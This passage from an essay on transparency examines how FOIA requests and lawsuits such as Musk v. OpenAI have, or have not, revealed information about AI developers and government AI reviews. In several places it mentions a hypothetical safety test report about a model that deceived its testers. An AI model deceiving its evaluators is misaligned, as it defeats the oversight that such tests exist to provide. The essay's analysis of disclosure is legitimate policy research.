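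Judges upheld the agency in 76.2 percent of the cases where its statements scored 0. In the others they ruled against it or put off a decision, for example by demanding more information. The quality of the statements had no statistically significant effect on the outcome.

This is fairly strong evidence that judges defer to agencies. It doesn't prove that they reached the wrong results, since an agency can give a poor explanation for withholding a real secret. Nor does the lack of a significant effect prove that the quality of an explanation never matters, especially when agencies win most cases. But if judges seldom penalize bad explanations, agencies have little reason to write good ones, and requesters lose their main source of information about the file's contents.

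Requesters who win in court may still lose on appeal. An older Department of Justice note describes a 1979 case, the first of its kind, in which a judge read two classified FBI documents in private, questioned officials and ordered the release of particular sentences. The department says appeals courts have often, though not always, overturned such orders.

However, counting judgments misses the records an agency releases during a suit. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked the Pentagon for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute covered 2,000 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Seven years into the lawsuit, an outside expert appointed by the judge examined a sample and questioned some of the withholding. The Pentagon then reviewed the records again and released many of them, including the text of an Associated Press news report. It had not disclosed to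 the court that it was withholding a published article. The success rate might be higher if judges examined records this closely more often, but they can rarely assign an expert to do it.

### Civil cases that reach trial

Few companies have to defend a case at a public trial. The law professor Marc Galanter found in *The Vanishing Trial* (2004) that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5 percent in 1962 to 1.8 percent in 2002. In recent years it has been below 1 percent, according to the federal courts' annual tables.

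Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the civil cases in two federal districts had ended in settlement. Judges dismissed or decided many of the others, and their rulings can put documents in the public court file without a trial.

The 1 percent figure probably understates the chance of a trial in a large dispute with a technology company. The federal docket includes many prisoners' petitions and appeals over Social Security benefits, which hardly ever involve a jury. It also includes thousands of nearly identical injury claims against the same manufacturer, and these often settle together after a few test trials. The statistics count the settled cases as having had no trial, even though the public may have learned a good deal about the product from exhibits in the test trials.

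These suits are also a selected set because each one, unlike a FOIA request, needed a legal claim. There are no statistics on how many documents about AI safety never became relevant to a claim.

### One million pages

The best-known figures on how much discovery material reaches a trial come from a survey of Fortune 200 companies. The business groups Lawyers for Civil Justice, the Civil Justice Reform Group and the US Chamber Institute for Legal Reform carried it out for a 2010 conference on civil litigation. For major cases that went to trial in 2008, the companies reported producing an average of 4,980,441 pages in discovery, and lawyers marked an average of 4,772 pages as exhibits.

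For every million pages produced, that gives:

4,772 ÷ 4,980,441 × 1,000,000 ≈ 958 pages

Roughly one page in a thousand became an exhibit. The business groups wanted courts to limit discovery and cited this ratio as evidence of waste, so they had a reason to publicize a dramatic number. Companies also chose whether to answer the survey, which covered unusually large cases. In 2009, the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, found that in a typical federal case with discovery, the median cost of the whole lawsuit was about $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants, too little to produce five million pages. A lawsuit against a leading AI developer is likely to be closer to the survey's cases than to the typical one.

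The public may see fewer than 958 pages, because the judge may exclude or seal a marked exhibit, or the lawyers may never use it. The public may also see more, because the figure leaves out papers attached to motions and testimony about documents that stay out of evidence. The survey's ratio applies only to cases that went to trial. If a case settles early, the public may see no pages at all.

About 0.1 percent of the million pages would become exhibits, and lawyers would choose them for their relevance to the case. Most of the pages will be duplicates, calendar entries and routine email. The invented test report would be among the first documents marked if it helped to prove the plaintiff's claim, but if it was irrelevant to the claim, it would probably stay among the 999,042 pages that don't become exhibits, however alarming it was.

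### Counting what matters

In all of these counts, a trivial page has the same weight as an important one. The news article that the *Washington Post* got from the Pentagon counts as a release of formerly secret material, just as a plan for the rescue would. A single email from a chief executive may matter more than the other 957 pages of exhibits.

The 2019 Reuters investigation of product liability litigation came closer to measuring importance, because its reporters looked at what the secret material was about. They found sealed health or safety information in 55 of the 115 groups of cases they examined, or 48 percent. Those 55 groups contained nearly 250,000 individual lawsuits over deaths and injuries. In 85 percent of the instances where the reporters found such material under seal, the judge had not explained why.

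The true share could be higher than 48 percent, because a reporter can tell that a sealed filing is important only if something public describes it, such as a motion, a later ruling or a leak.

Reuters studied cases about drugs, vehicles and other consumer products that had allegedly hurt large numbers of people. Judges have the most obvious reason to refuse secrecy in such cases, because other customers may still be using the product. That reason would be weaker if an AI developer asked to seal a report about a model that had deceived its testers but had not yet injured anyone.

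## What FOIA requests about AI have produced

The AI requests that have reached court concern how agencies use AI and how they oversee the companies that develop it. Nobody can request records from a government project to build the most capable AI models, because the US government does not yet build them. *Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, filed in September 2026, comes closest so far to testing how FOIA would apply to such a project, because officials cited national security to withhold records about unreleased models.

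### The unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. A developer that takes part gives the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before anyone else outside the company can use it. Selected "trusted partners" also get access before the public.

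Officials also had to devise a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models the order covers. The director of the NSA makes that decision, according to Fortune (2026). The order explicitly does not create mandatory licensing, but a legal summary on Mondaq warns that companies may find it too risky not to participate.

The government was restricting models before the framework was ready. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), Mythos 5 first became available again only to trusted partners, whom officials did not name. The bureau lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

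On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the administration would not publish the final version. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the June order classified the benchmarking process and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. The official replied that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

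Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told her there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a FOIA request for the framework. He called final agency decisions like this one "textbook public records".

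### From request to lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent its own requests on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the program. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced by the White House in July through which the government and companies find and fix security holes in software. It requested expedited processing, which agencies have ten days to grant or deny.

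In *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, El-Mallawany (2026) described under oath how agencies responded to the requests. The cyber director's office wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email. By September 1, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security had not acknowledged receiving their requests.

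The excuse about resources may have been true. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) received 13 requests, processed 110 and had a backlog of 144. But the first item on Protect Democracy's list was a single finished document that officials had just gone over with AI companies, so it should have been easy to find.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order a judge can issue before deciding the whole case. It wanted the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and hand over whatever was not exempt by September 30. It argued that new models were passing through the review every few weeks under rules nobody could examine, and that Congress was about to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, on which GOLD EAGLE depended.

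In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasted the government's silence with the detailed reports on the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI and outside evaluators had published within about six weeks. It also said it was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage.

The lawsuit got a faster response than the requests had. By September 15 the science office had released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

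Outside the court, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right also asked the President to publish the framework, in a letter that Semafor first reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the two groups that led the effort, thanked the administration for its work on AI but wrote that the framework "must be public".

### The answer of October 30

In mid-September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. Protect Democracy dropped its request for the identity of every company that had taken part or been invited.

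On October 30 the cyber director's office replied by letter for all four agencies. They had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying Vaughn index, both of which Protect Democracy posted online.

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
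|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The agencies said they could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement. That is accurate, but such agreements usually commit an agency to search and respond by a certain date, and leave it free to claim exemptions.

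### How well the exemptions fit

The government's most serious claim is that the framework and the messages about trusted partners are classified. It wrote that disclosing them could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", which is very close to the Top Secret standard of "exceptionally grave damage". In August, however, a White House official had implied that the framework was not classified.

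Several explanations could reconcile the two. The official, who spoke anonymously to a reporter, may have been careless, and a judge is unlikely to treat such a remark as binding on the government. A senior official may also have classified the framework after August 3, which is allowed even after a FOIA request arrives. Or the document may repeat parts of the benchmarking process, which the June order classified, but then officials would normally have to black out those parts and release the rest.

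The meetings with companies make the claim harder to believe. If the framework was already classified when officials went through it with industry staff on August 4, everyone in the room should have had a security clearance. The people who described it to reporters that day would also have disclosed classified information.

The government has better reasons for hiding the names of the trusted partners. A foreign intelligence service that wanted an unreleased model could use the names to find organizations with a copy, some of which are probably easier to hack than the developer. The agencies also said that the names came from confidential customer lists submitted for national security purposes. Companies normally keep customer lists private, which is most of what Exemption 4 now requires. The government cleared these partners for access, so the public has an interest in knowing whether officials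 favored particular companies, but FOIA does not let a judge weigh that interest against a valid Exemption 4 claim.

The government based its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. But officials wrote the framework themselves, and a list of customers is not a cyber threat indicator or, on its face, a defensive measure. The claim therefore looks weak, unless the documents contain technical details that their titles don't suggest.

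The government has a strong case for withholding the draft executive order under Exemption 5. Officials wrote the draft nine days before the President signed the final version, and it includes discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law.

The deliberative process privilege is harder to apply to the framework, because the framework is finished and the government has shown it to outsiders. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies cannot use the privilege to hide their "working law", the policies they actually apply. The government could argue that a voluntary framework is not law, although it determines who can use a new model first.

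The presidential communications privilege can protect final documents too, so Hammond was too quick to assume that a final decision must be public. But the privilege has limits. In 2013 Judge Ellen Huvelle, who sat on the same court that is hearing Protect Democracy's case, ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had circulated well beyond the President's close advisers. She objected to governing by "secret law". Officials have circulated the AI framework even more widely by showing it to companies.

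Unlike most FOIA plaintiffs in national security cases, Protect Democracy therefore has evidence that seems to contradict the agency, namely the text of the June order and the official's remark. A judge could order the government to explain who classified the seven-page framework and when, or could read it in private. But judges rarely overrule agencies on classified records. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claims by November 6.

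### What came out anyway

The index itself shows that the framework is only seven pages long and is dated one day before the President's deadline. Officials were naming trusted partners by June 25, more than a month before the framework existed, and were still doing so on September 17. The government cited only the draft order as a record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. This suggests that the agencies found no separate memo explaining why the programs were lawful, though one could exist in an office that Protect Democracy did not ask. The index also lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, and it is unclear whether the agencies had none in writing or didn't find any.

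Reporters learned more from people who had attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limited employee access. Officials from several agencies would share the review work. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

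That last detail matters for safety because a company that submits only a nearly finished model may already have been using earlier versions internally for months, and the review would not examine what those versions did.

All of this was public on August 4, three days before Protect Democracy filed its requests, so the public learned more from the leaks in a day than from FOIA in the next three months. But leaks are hard to check and easy to get wrong. Axios reported that the framework excluded open models, which anyone can download and modify. Mitchell's sources agreed but added that officials were considering including them later. Outsiders could not read the text to see how firm the exclusion was. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

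The leaks also came from people the government had chosen to brief. If a government project did all its work in-house, it would brief fewer outsiders, and reporters would have to rely on the project's employees, who could lose their jobs or go to prison for talking.

### The NSA and the Pentagon

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, sued the NSA in April 2024 for records on how the agency uses AI. The ACLU asked for recent studies, planning documents and reports, including any about the effects on Americans' privacy.

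Inspectors general from the NSA and the Defense Department had publicly acknowledged evaluating the NSA's adoption of AI, so the agency could hardly give a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist. But it does not have to release the findings. The 1959 law that protects information about the NSA's activities could cover most of them, and the rest may be classified. The ACLU knew to ask about the evaluation only because officials had mentioned it in public.

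A journalist's suit over the Defense Department's AI records involved about 5,000 withheld pages and a different secrecy law. After the *Milner* ruling narrowed Exemption 2, Congress gave the department a new law to use instead, covering "critical infrastructure security information", meaning information that would reveal weaknesses in the department's infrastructure that an enemy could exploit to do serious damage. The department can withhold such information only if a senior official also determines in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the danger.

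The suit led to a ruling on this exemption in September 2024. The dispute matters for government AI projects because almost any AI system the military depends on could be described as infrastructure, and a report on how the system fails is by definition a report on its weaknesses. The hypothetical report on a deceptive model would fit that description much better than it fits the law's older examples, such as explosives and pipelines. If courts read the law broadly, the Pentagon could withhold safety tests without classifying them.

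In September 2026 Democracy Defenders Fund brought another suit against the department, on behalf of The War Horse, a nonprofit news organization that covers the military. The War Horse wants records of senior officials' own use of generative AI, meaning tools that produce text or images on request. The department had refused to disclose them, according to the fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

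### An advisory commission that lost

The clearest victory for a requester was against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to recommend how the country should use AI for defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and several other members worked for technology companies that sold to the government. It met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked for the commission's records and sued in September 2019.

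The government argued that the commission was not an agency because it only gave advice. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December 2019, although it has worked for the National Security Council. He ruled this way mainly because FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had called the commission an independent establishment of the federal government in the law that created it. In June 2020 he ruled that the commission was also an advisory committee, so a separate law required it to open its meetings and publish its papers.

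The best-known document EPIC obtained is a May 2019 presentation about China's technology industry. It treated the Chinese government's demand for surveillance as an advantage in developing AI, since the state was an early and generous customer. Journalists used it to show what the commission's members were hearing before they made their recommendations.

That is useful to know about a body led by people with a financial interest in its advice. The document is about policy, though, and the commission did not build or test any models. The ruling mainly shows that a few words in the law creating a government AI project could decide whether FOIA applied to it. Congress could settle the matter by calling the project an independent establishment.

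### What officials type into a chatbot

Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the Trump administration, filed a complaint in October 2025 about the use of AI to find regulations to weaken or repeal. Its president, Skye Perryman, said the public had a right to know how far officials were relying on "unreliable and unproven AI tools" (quoted in Mintz, 2025).

The Department of Housing and Urban Development also replied to a FOIA request from the group. The department treated employees' exchanges with AI as part of its deliberations, and therefore exempt from disclosure under Exemption 5. The Freedom of the Press Foundation regards this as an expansion of a privilege that agencies already abuse.

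There is a stronger case for protecting what an official typed into a chatbot than for protecting what the model wrote back. The department's position has some logic, because trying out an argument on a chatbot is similar to trying it out on a colleague, and officials might stop if reporters could read the results. But the privilege exists to protect candor between people who advise the government, and a chatbot will not become less candid because someone might publish its answers. If a model's mistaken summary of a regulation led to the regulation's repeal, that summary would be the most important record in the file.

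Some of these exchanges with AI may never be saved, and FOIA requests can't retrieve records that don't exist. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI.

An agency might make the same argument about the hypothetical test report, which contains excerpts from the model's output, by calling the testers' conversations with the model deliberative. The argument should fail because the testers were recording how the model behaved, which is factual material, rather than asking it for advice.

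### Which records get out

The records obtained through requests are mostly about the use of AI on people. In 2019, researchers at Georgetown University published documents from public records requests showing that Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the FBI had run facial recognition searches on millions of driver's license photos without the drivers' knowledge. The requests could reveal these searches because state motor vehicle departments, which are civilian bodies, had kept records of them.

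Similar requests to local police exposed Clearview AI, a company that had built a facial recognition tool from billions of photos it had copied from the internet. In late 2019, the Atlanta police released a file that included a confidential legal memo written for Clearview. The company had given the memo to police departments to reassure them that the tool was lawful. The police released the file under Georgia's open records law, not FOIA, but under either law a private company's document can become public without a lawsuit against the company if the company has given the government a copy.

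These examples support the prediction that civilian agencies disclose more than security agencies, but Protect Democracy's case complicates it. None of the four agencies it sued is an intelligence agency, and three deal largely with science, trade or finance. Together they withheld all of the final 60 pages, citing classification for everything except the draft order. Civilian agencies have to protect classified information just as the NSA does, so putting an AI project in a science agency would not make the project open if national security officials could classify its work.

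None of the releases described above includes test results for a frontier model. The government has published some test results without being asked. According to Gizmodo, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation shares information with the public about the capabilities of the models it tests. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the center for publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models and for making its findings available to other researchers.

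But the center isn't required to publish its findings, and in the same month the White House issued a directive restricting it. If the center stopped publishing them, outsiders would have to request them under FOIA, and the companies whose models it had tested could object to the release.

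## What Musk's lawsuit made public about OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public thousands of pages of the company's internal messages and sworn testimony. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He accused Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The case fits well with Zambrano's argument that discovery can inform the public even when the plaintiff loses. However, most of what came out was about money and power, and much less was about dangerous models.

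### From complaint to verdict

Musk first sued in a California state court on February 29, 2024. Within a week, OpenAI published some of his old emails on its website to show that he had once wanted a for-profit company. Musk dropped the suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. In November, his lawyers filed dozens of the founders' emails with the court. Musk had sent or received most of them and already had copies, so neither release depended on discovery.

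Discovery then produced documents that Musk had never seen. In 2025 the lawyers questioned the main people involved, and excerpts from Ilya Sutskever's October 1 deposition were public by early November. The journalist Alex Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, described a much larger release in January 2026. Its thousands of pages included parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The release also covered two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had helped remove Altman in 2023.

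The trial opened in Oakland on April 27 and lasted three weeks. Anyone could listen to it live from May 4. Atkins (2026) reported in *Calif. District OKs Civil Court Audio Feeds Including Musk Trial* that the court had just changed its rules to let judges stream audio, but not video, of civil jury trials.

After deliberating for about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, missing both the two-year and three-year deadlines that applied to his claims. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. The public therefore has the evidence but no ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise.

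Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The Ringer, whose reporter attended part of the trial, wrote that an appeals court was unlikely to overturn a jury's finding of fact.

### Founding and control

*All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), by the technology site The Verge, goes through the exhibits from the trial's first days. It quotes a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed a laboratory to create "the first general AI". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right course was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

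By September 2017 the founders were arguing about who would run a planned for-profit company. A draft ownership table gave Musk 51.2 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11 percent each. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they told Altman they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

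These emails show that the people trying to build AGI privately worried that one of them might become a dictator, and that they could not agree on how to prevent it. OpenAI's public announcements from those years barely hinted at this.

In one exchange from July 2017, after Musk wrote that China would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's technology, his co-founder Brockman laid out a path for the organization: a research nonprofit through 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "government project (when: ??)". He gave no details about the government project.

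If the founders had been government officials, their agency could have withheld most of the 2017 argument under FOIA's Exemption 5, which protects discussions that precede a decision. Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's diary. The Ringer reported that he asked in it when he would ever "truly own my destiny". An official's private diary would probably count as a personal record, which FOIA does not cover.

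### Money and Microsoft

In August 2018, Altman sent Musk the terms for investing in OpenAI's new for-profit partnership. The terms included a warning to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

Microsoft soon became the most important investor. In October 2020, after Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, Altman texted him that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of its GPT-3 model to use in Microsoft's products. He said OpenAI could still release its work independently, and that taking Microsoft's money was the way to raise many billions of dollars "with the least compromise". Two years later, after reading that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, Musk called it "a bait and switch", and Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad."

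The lawsuit also revealed how rich some of the people making decisions were. According to Heath, Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board, which included him, removed Altman. At Sutskever's deposition, his lawyer told him not to say what his shares were worth, but the January release included the figure. He testified that he had not been worried about losing the shares.

The Ringer reported that details from the trial had prompted Republican politicians to ask about Altman's possible conflicts of interest.

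### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Its only public explanation for removing him was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Sutskever gave a much fuller account in his deposition.

Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked him to put his concerns in writing. He began his 52-page memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he believed that the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to those directors because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he thought that the board had rushed it because its members were inexperienced.

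Sutskever also described a proposal, made the weekend after Altman's removal, to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed the idea but said the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. Reporters had written about the approach at the time, but Sutskever, who had been on the call with Anthropic's leaders, confirmed it under oath.

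The questioning also exposed weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of its screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever also wrote in it that Y Combinator, a startup investor that Altman had once run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had apparently heard it from another executive, and he never checked it with that executive. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

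Someone who had read only a leaked copy of the memo would not have known how little of it the author had verified. FOIA requesters face the same problem because they get only documents.

### Safety practice

Some of the founding emails describe safety plans against which OpenAI's later conduct can be judged. In October 2015 Altman proposed a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he wrote that the bylaws would require the directors' consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

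OpenAI and Microsoft later set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before that board had reviewed it. The test came up again at the trial when Rosie Campbell testified. She is a former OpenAI employee who worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for advanced AI.

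OpenAI closed that team in 2024. Earlier that year it had closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Musk's lawyers used the closures to argue that the company had drifted from its mission. The inference is reasonable, but closing a team doesn't prove that its work stopped, since a company can move the researchers to other teams.

Sutskever's memo also mentions the deployment board. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the board. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, had gone through the board's review, Sutskever did not know. He also admitted that he had not really known whether Altman was for or against a review.

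Murati had been closer to these events. In video testimony shown on May 6, she said Altman had deceived senior leaders and was "creating chaos", according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive because she feared the company would fall apart. Her criticism is more believable because she was not trying to justify his removal.

Toner and McCauley also testified about the board's loss of trust in Altman. Toner had already said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

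All this evidence is about whether managers followed the company's safety procedures and told each other the truth about them. It includes very little about what the safety reviews found. The public learned that Microsoft had tested a model in India without a review, but not what a review would have shown.

### How old the news was

The table lists one or two events from each part of the story, with the date by which the lawsuit had made each public. Some of the later messages may have come out a few months earlier, in the January release.

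| Event | Date | Public by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman proposes the laboratory to Musk | June 2015 | November 2024 | 9 years, 5 months |
| Brockman and Sutskever object to Musk's control | September 2017 | November 2024 | 7 years, 2 months |
| Altman tells Musk that Microsoft has a copy of GPT-3 | October 2020 | April 2026 | 5 years, 6 months |
| Musk complains of a "bait and switch" | October 2022 | April 2026 | 3 years, 6 months |
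| Sutskever sends his memo to the directors | Fall 2023 | November 2025 | About 2 years |

The delays get shorter down the table mainly because everything came out between 2024 and 2026, regardless of when the events happened. A better measure of the lawsuit's speed is the 17 months between the federal complaint of August 2024 and the release of January 2026. That is less than half the time the NSA takes to answer a typical complex FOIA request. However, those 17 months began only when Musk sued, more than six years after he left the board.

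Journalists had often reported the more recent events before they came out in the lawsuit. The *New York Times* reported the India test in June 2024, and the *Wall Street Journal* described the evidence against Altman in March 2025. For 2022 and 2023, the lawsuit mostly added sworn confirmation and detail to stories that had leaked. It revealed more about OpenAI's early years, when fewer reporters were paying attention to it.

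Even the newest information in these disclosures was old by AI standards. The jury heard about the India test more than three years after GPT-4's release.

### What stayed hidden

Sutskever's full 52-page memo does not seem to have been published. His deposition made public its opening accusation, along with the titles and some of the contents of several sections. He had also written a similar memo about Brockman. The judge's order gave that memo to Musk's lawyers but did not make it public.

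Only parts of the depositions became public. The transcript of Sutskever's deposition that circulated in November 2025 jumps from page 132 to page 166 and from page 169 to page 300. Near the end, a lawyer for Microsoft objected that a question from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, involved material under a protective order. Molo withdrew the question, and it does not appear in that transcript.

Some material stayed out of the trial because one side objected to it. After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his removal, and it published only a short summary of the findings. At Musk's request, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred OpenAI, in its second pretrial order, from telling the jury about the investigation's scope or nature. The findings would probably have helped Altman. The public might have learned a lot from a full examination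 of the investigation, but neither side had much reason to want one.

OpenAI in turn persuaded the judge to exclude as hearsay a series of publicly available social media posts from May 17, 2024, in which a former executive explained why he left. On that day, Jan Leike, who had helped lead the Superalignment team, wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products at OpenAI.

Microsoft wanted to protect its business secrets. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had earlier ordered the parties to discuss sealing Microsoft's proprietary documents. Nine days after that order, the judge put off deciding whether to redact competitively sensitive parts of a damages expert's deposition because the parties were still negotiating.

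The biggest gap in what the lawsuit made public is technical information. The Verge listed 44 exhibits that the lawyers released on April 29 and 30. They include emails, texts, ownership tables and a photograph of a supercomputer delivery, but no safety test and no technical description of an unreleased model. Many of the next day's exhibits were records of donations, leases and taxes. The early exhibits naturally covered the years Musk knew best, because he was the first witness. But no test results for an unreleased model seem to have come out in the later weeks either.

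This result is somewhat disappointing for anyone who hoped a donor's lawsuit would expose something like the hypothetical test report. Musk's lawyers may have obtained similar documents that the protective order kept them from publishing. They may also have had little use for such documents. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI's main defense was that any harm to Musk occurred before 2021, and a safety test from 2025 could not help him rebut that.

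The clearest admission about a current training method came from Musk, the plaintiff. On April 30 OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning trained its own model to imitate them. According to AI Law Wiki, Musk answered "partly" and said that AI companies generally did this. The judge had allowed questions about xAI because its competition with OpenAI affected Musk's credibility and financial incentives. A rival that sues to expose a company's secrets therefore risks having to disclose information about its own methods.

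### A rival's choice of questions

Musk was an unusual plaintiff. He had helped found OpenAI, and he could afford years of litigation against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He also owned a competitor and plainly disliked Altman. The Ringer wrote that it was safe to assume he sued partly to force OpenAI to disclose embarrassing or proprietary information.

Musk's pursuit of a settlement could also have kept the evidence from the jury. The Ringer cites reports that two days before the trial he contacted OpenAI's founders about a settlement, and that Brockman turned him down. A deal would have canceled the live testimony, and probably the daily release of exhibits, when public interest was highest.

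Each side then chose which evidence to show. Musk's lawyers used the idealistic emails of 2015 as evidence of a promise to run a charity. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that Musk had sought control and had known about the for-profit plans for years. The 2018 investment terms and Musk's public complaint about Microsoft in 2020 helped the defense mainly because of their dates. Readers therefore know a lot about when Musk became suspicious, a question that was very important to the verdict but is of little interest otherwise.

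Some exhibits are just gossip. In a 2018 email, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, passed on a rumor that some DeepMind employees met in a London coffee shop without their phones so that their boss, Demis Hassabis, could not spy on them. Hassabis was not a party to the case and had no chance to answer. Other messages are personal. In February 2023, Altman texted Musk, "You're my hero" (Fortune, 2026).

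Sworn testimony can also be unreliable, because people forget what happened eight years ago and some claim to forget when it suits them. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that witnesses had said 150 to 200 times that they could not recall something, nearly always on Musk's side, though this was an opponent's count. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), published two weeks into the trial, a reporter had not yet seen a "smoking-gun document" and described the case as a contest over whom to trust.

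Even so, this evidence is better than what OpenAI had chosen to publish about itself. The founders wrote most of the 2015 and 2017 emails before they had any reason to expect a lawsuit, and if one side quoted an exchange unfairly, the other side's lawyers could produce the rest. Witnesses had to answer hostile questions, which is how the public learned that Sutskever had not checked parts of his memo. Company press statements are not tested in this way. When the *New York Times* asked about the India test in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4 and later confirmed that it had used an early version. A witness who knowingly made the same false denial under oath would have risked prosecution for perjury.

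## What copyright and state lawsuits made public

Musk's lawyers looked for evidence of broken promises and mostly found arguments about money and control. Cases brought by authors over copied books, and by state attorneys general over harm to the public, have revealed much more than Musk's about where companies got their training data, and some of what one company knew about the risks its chatbots posed to children.

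### Anthropic's book scanning

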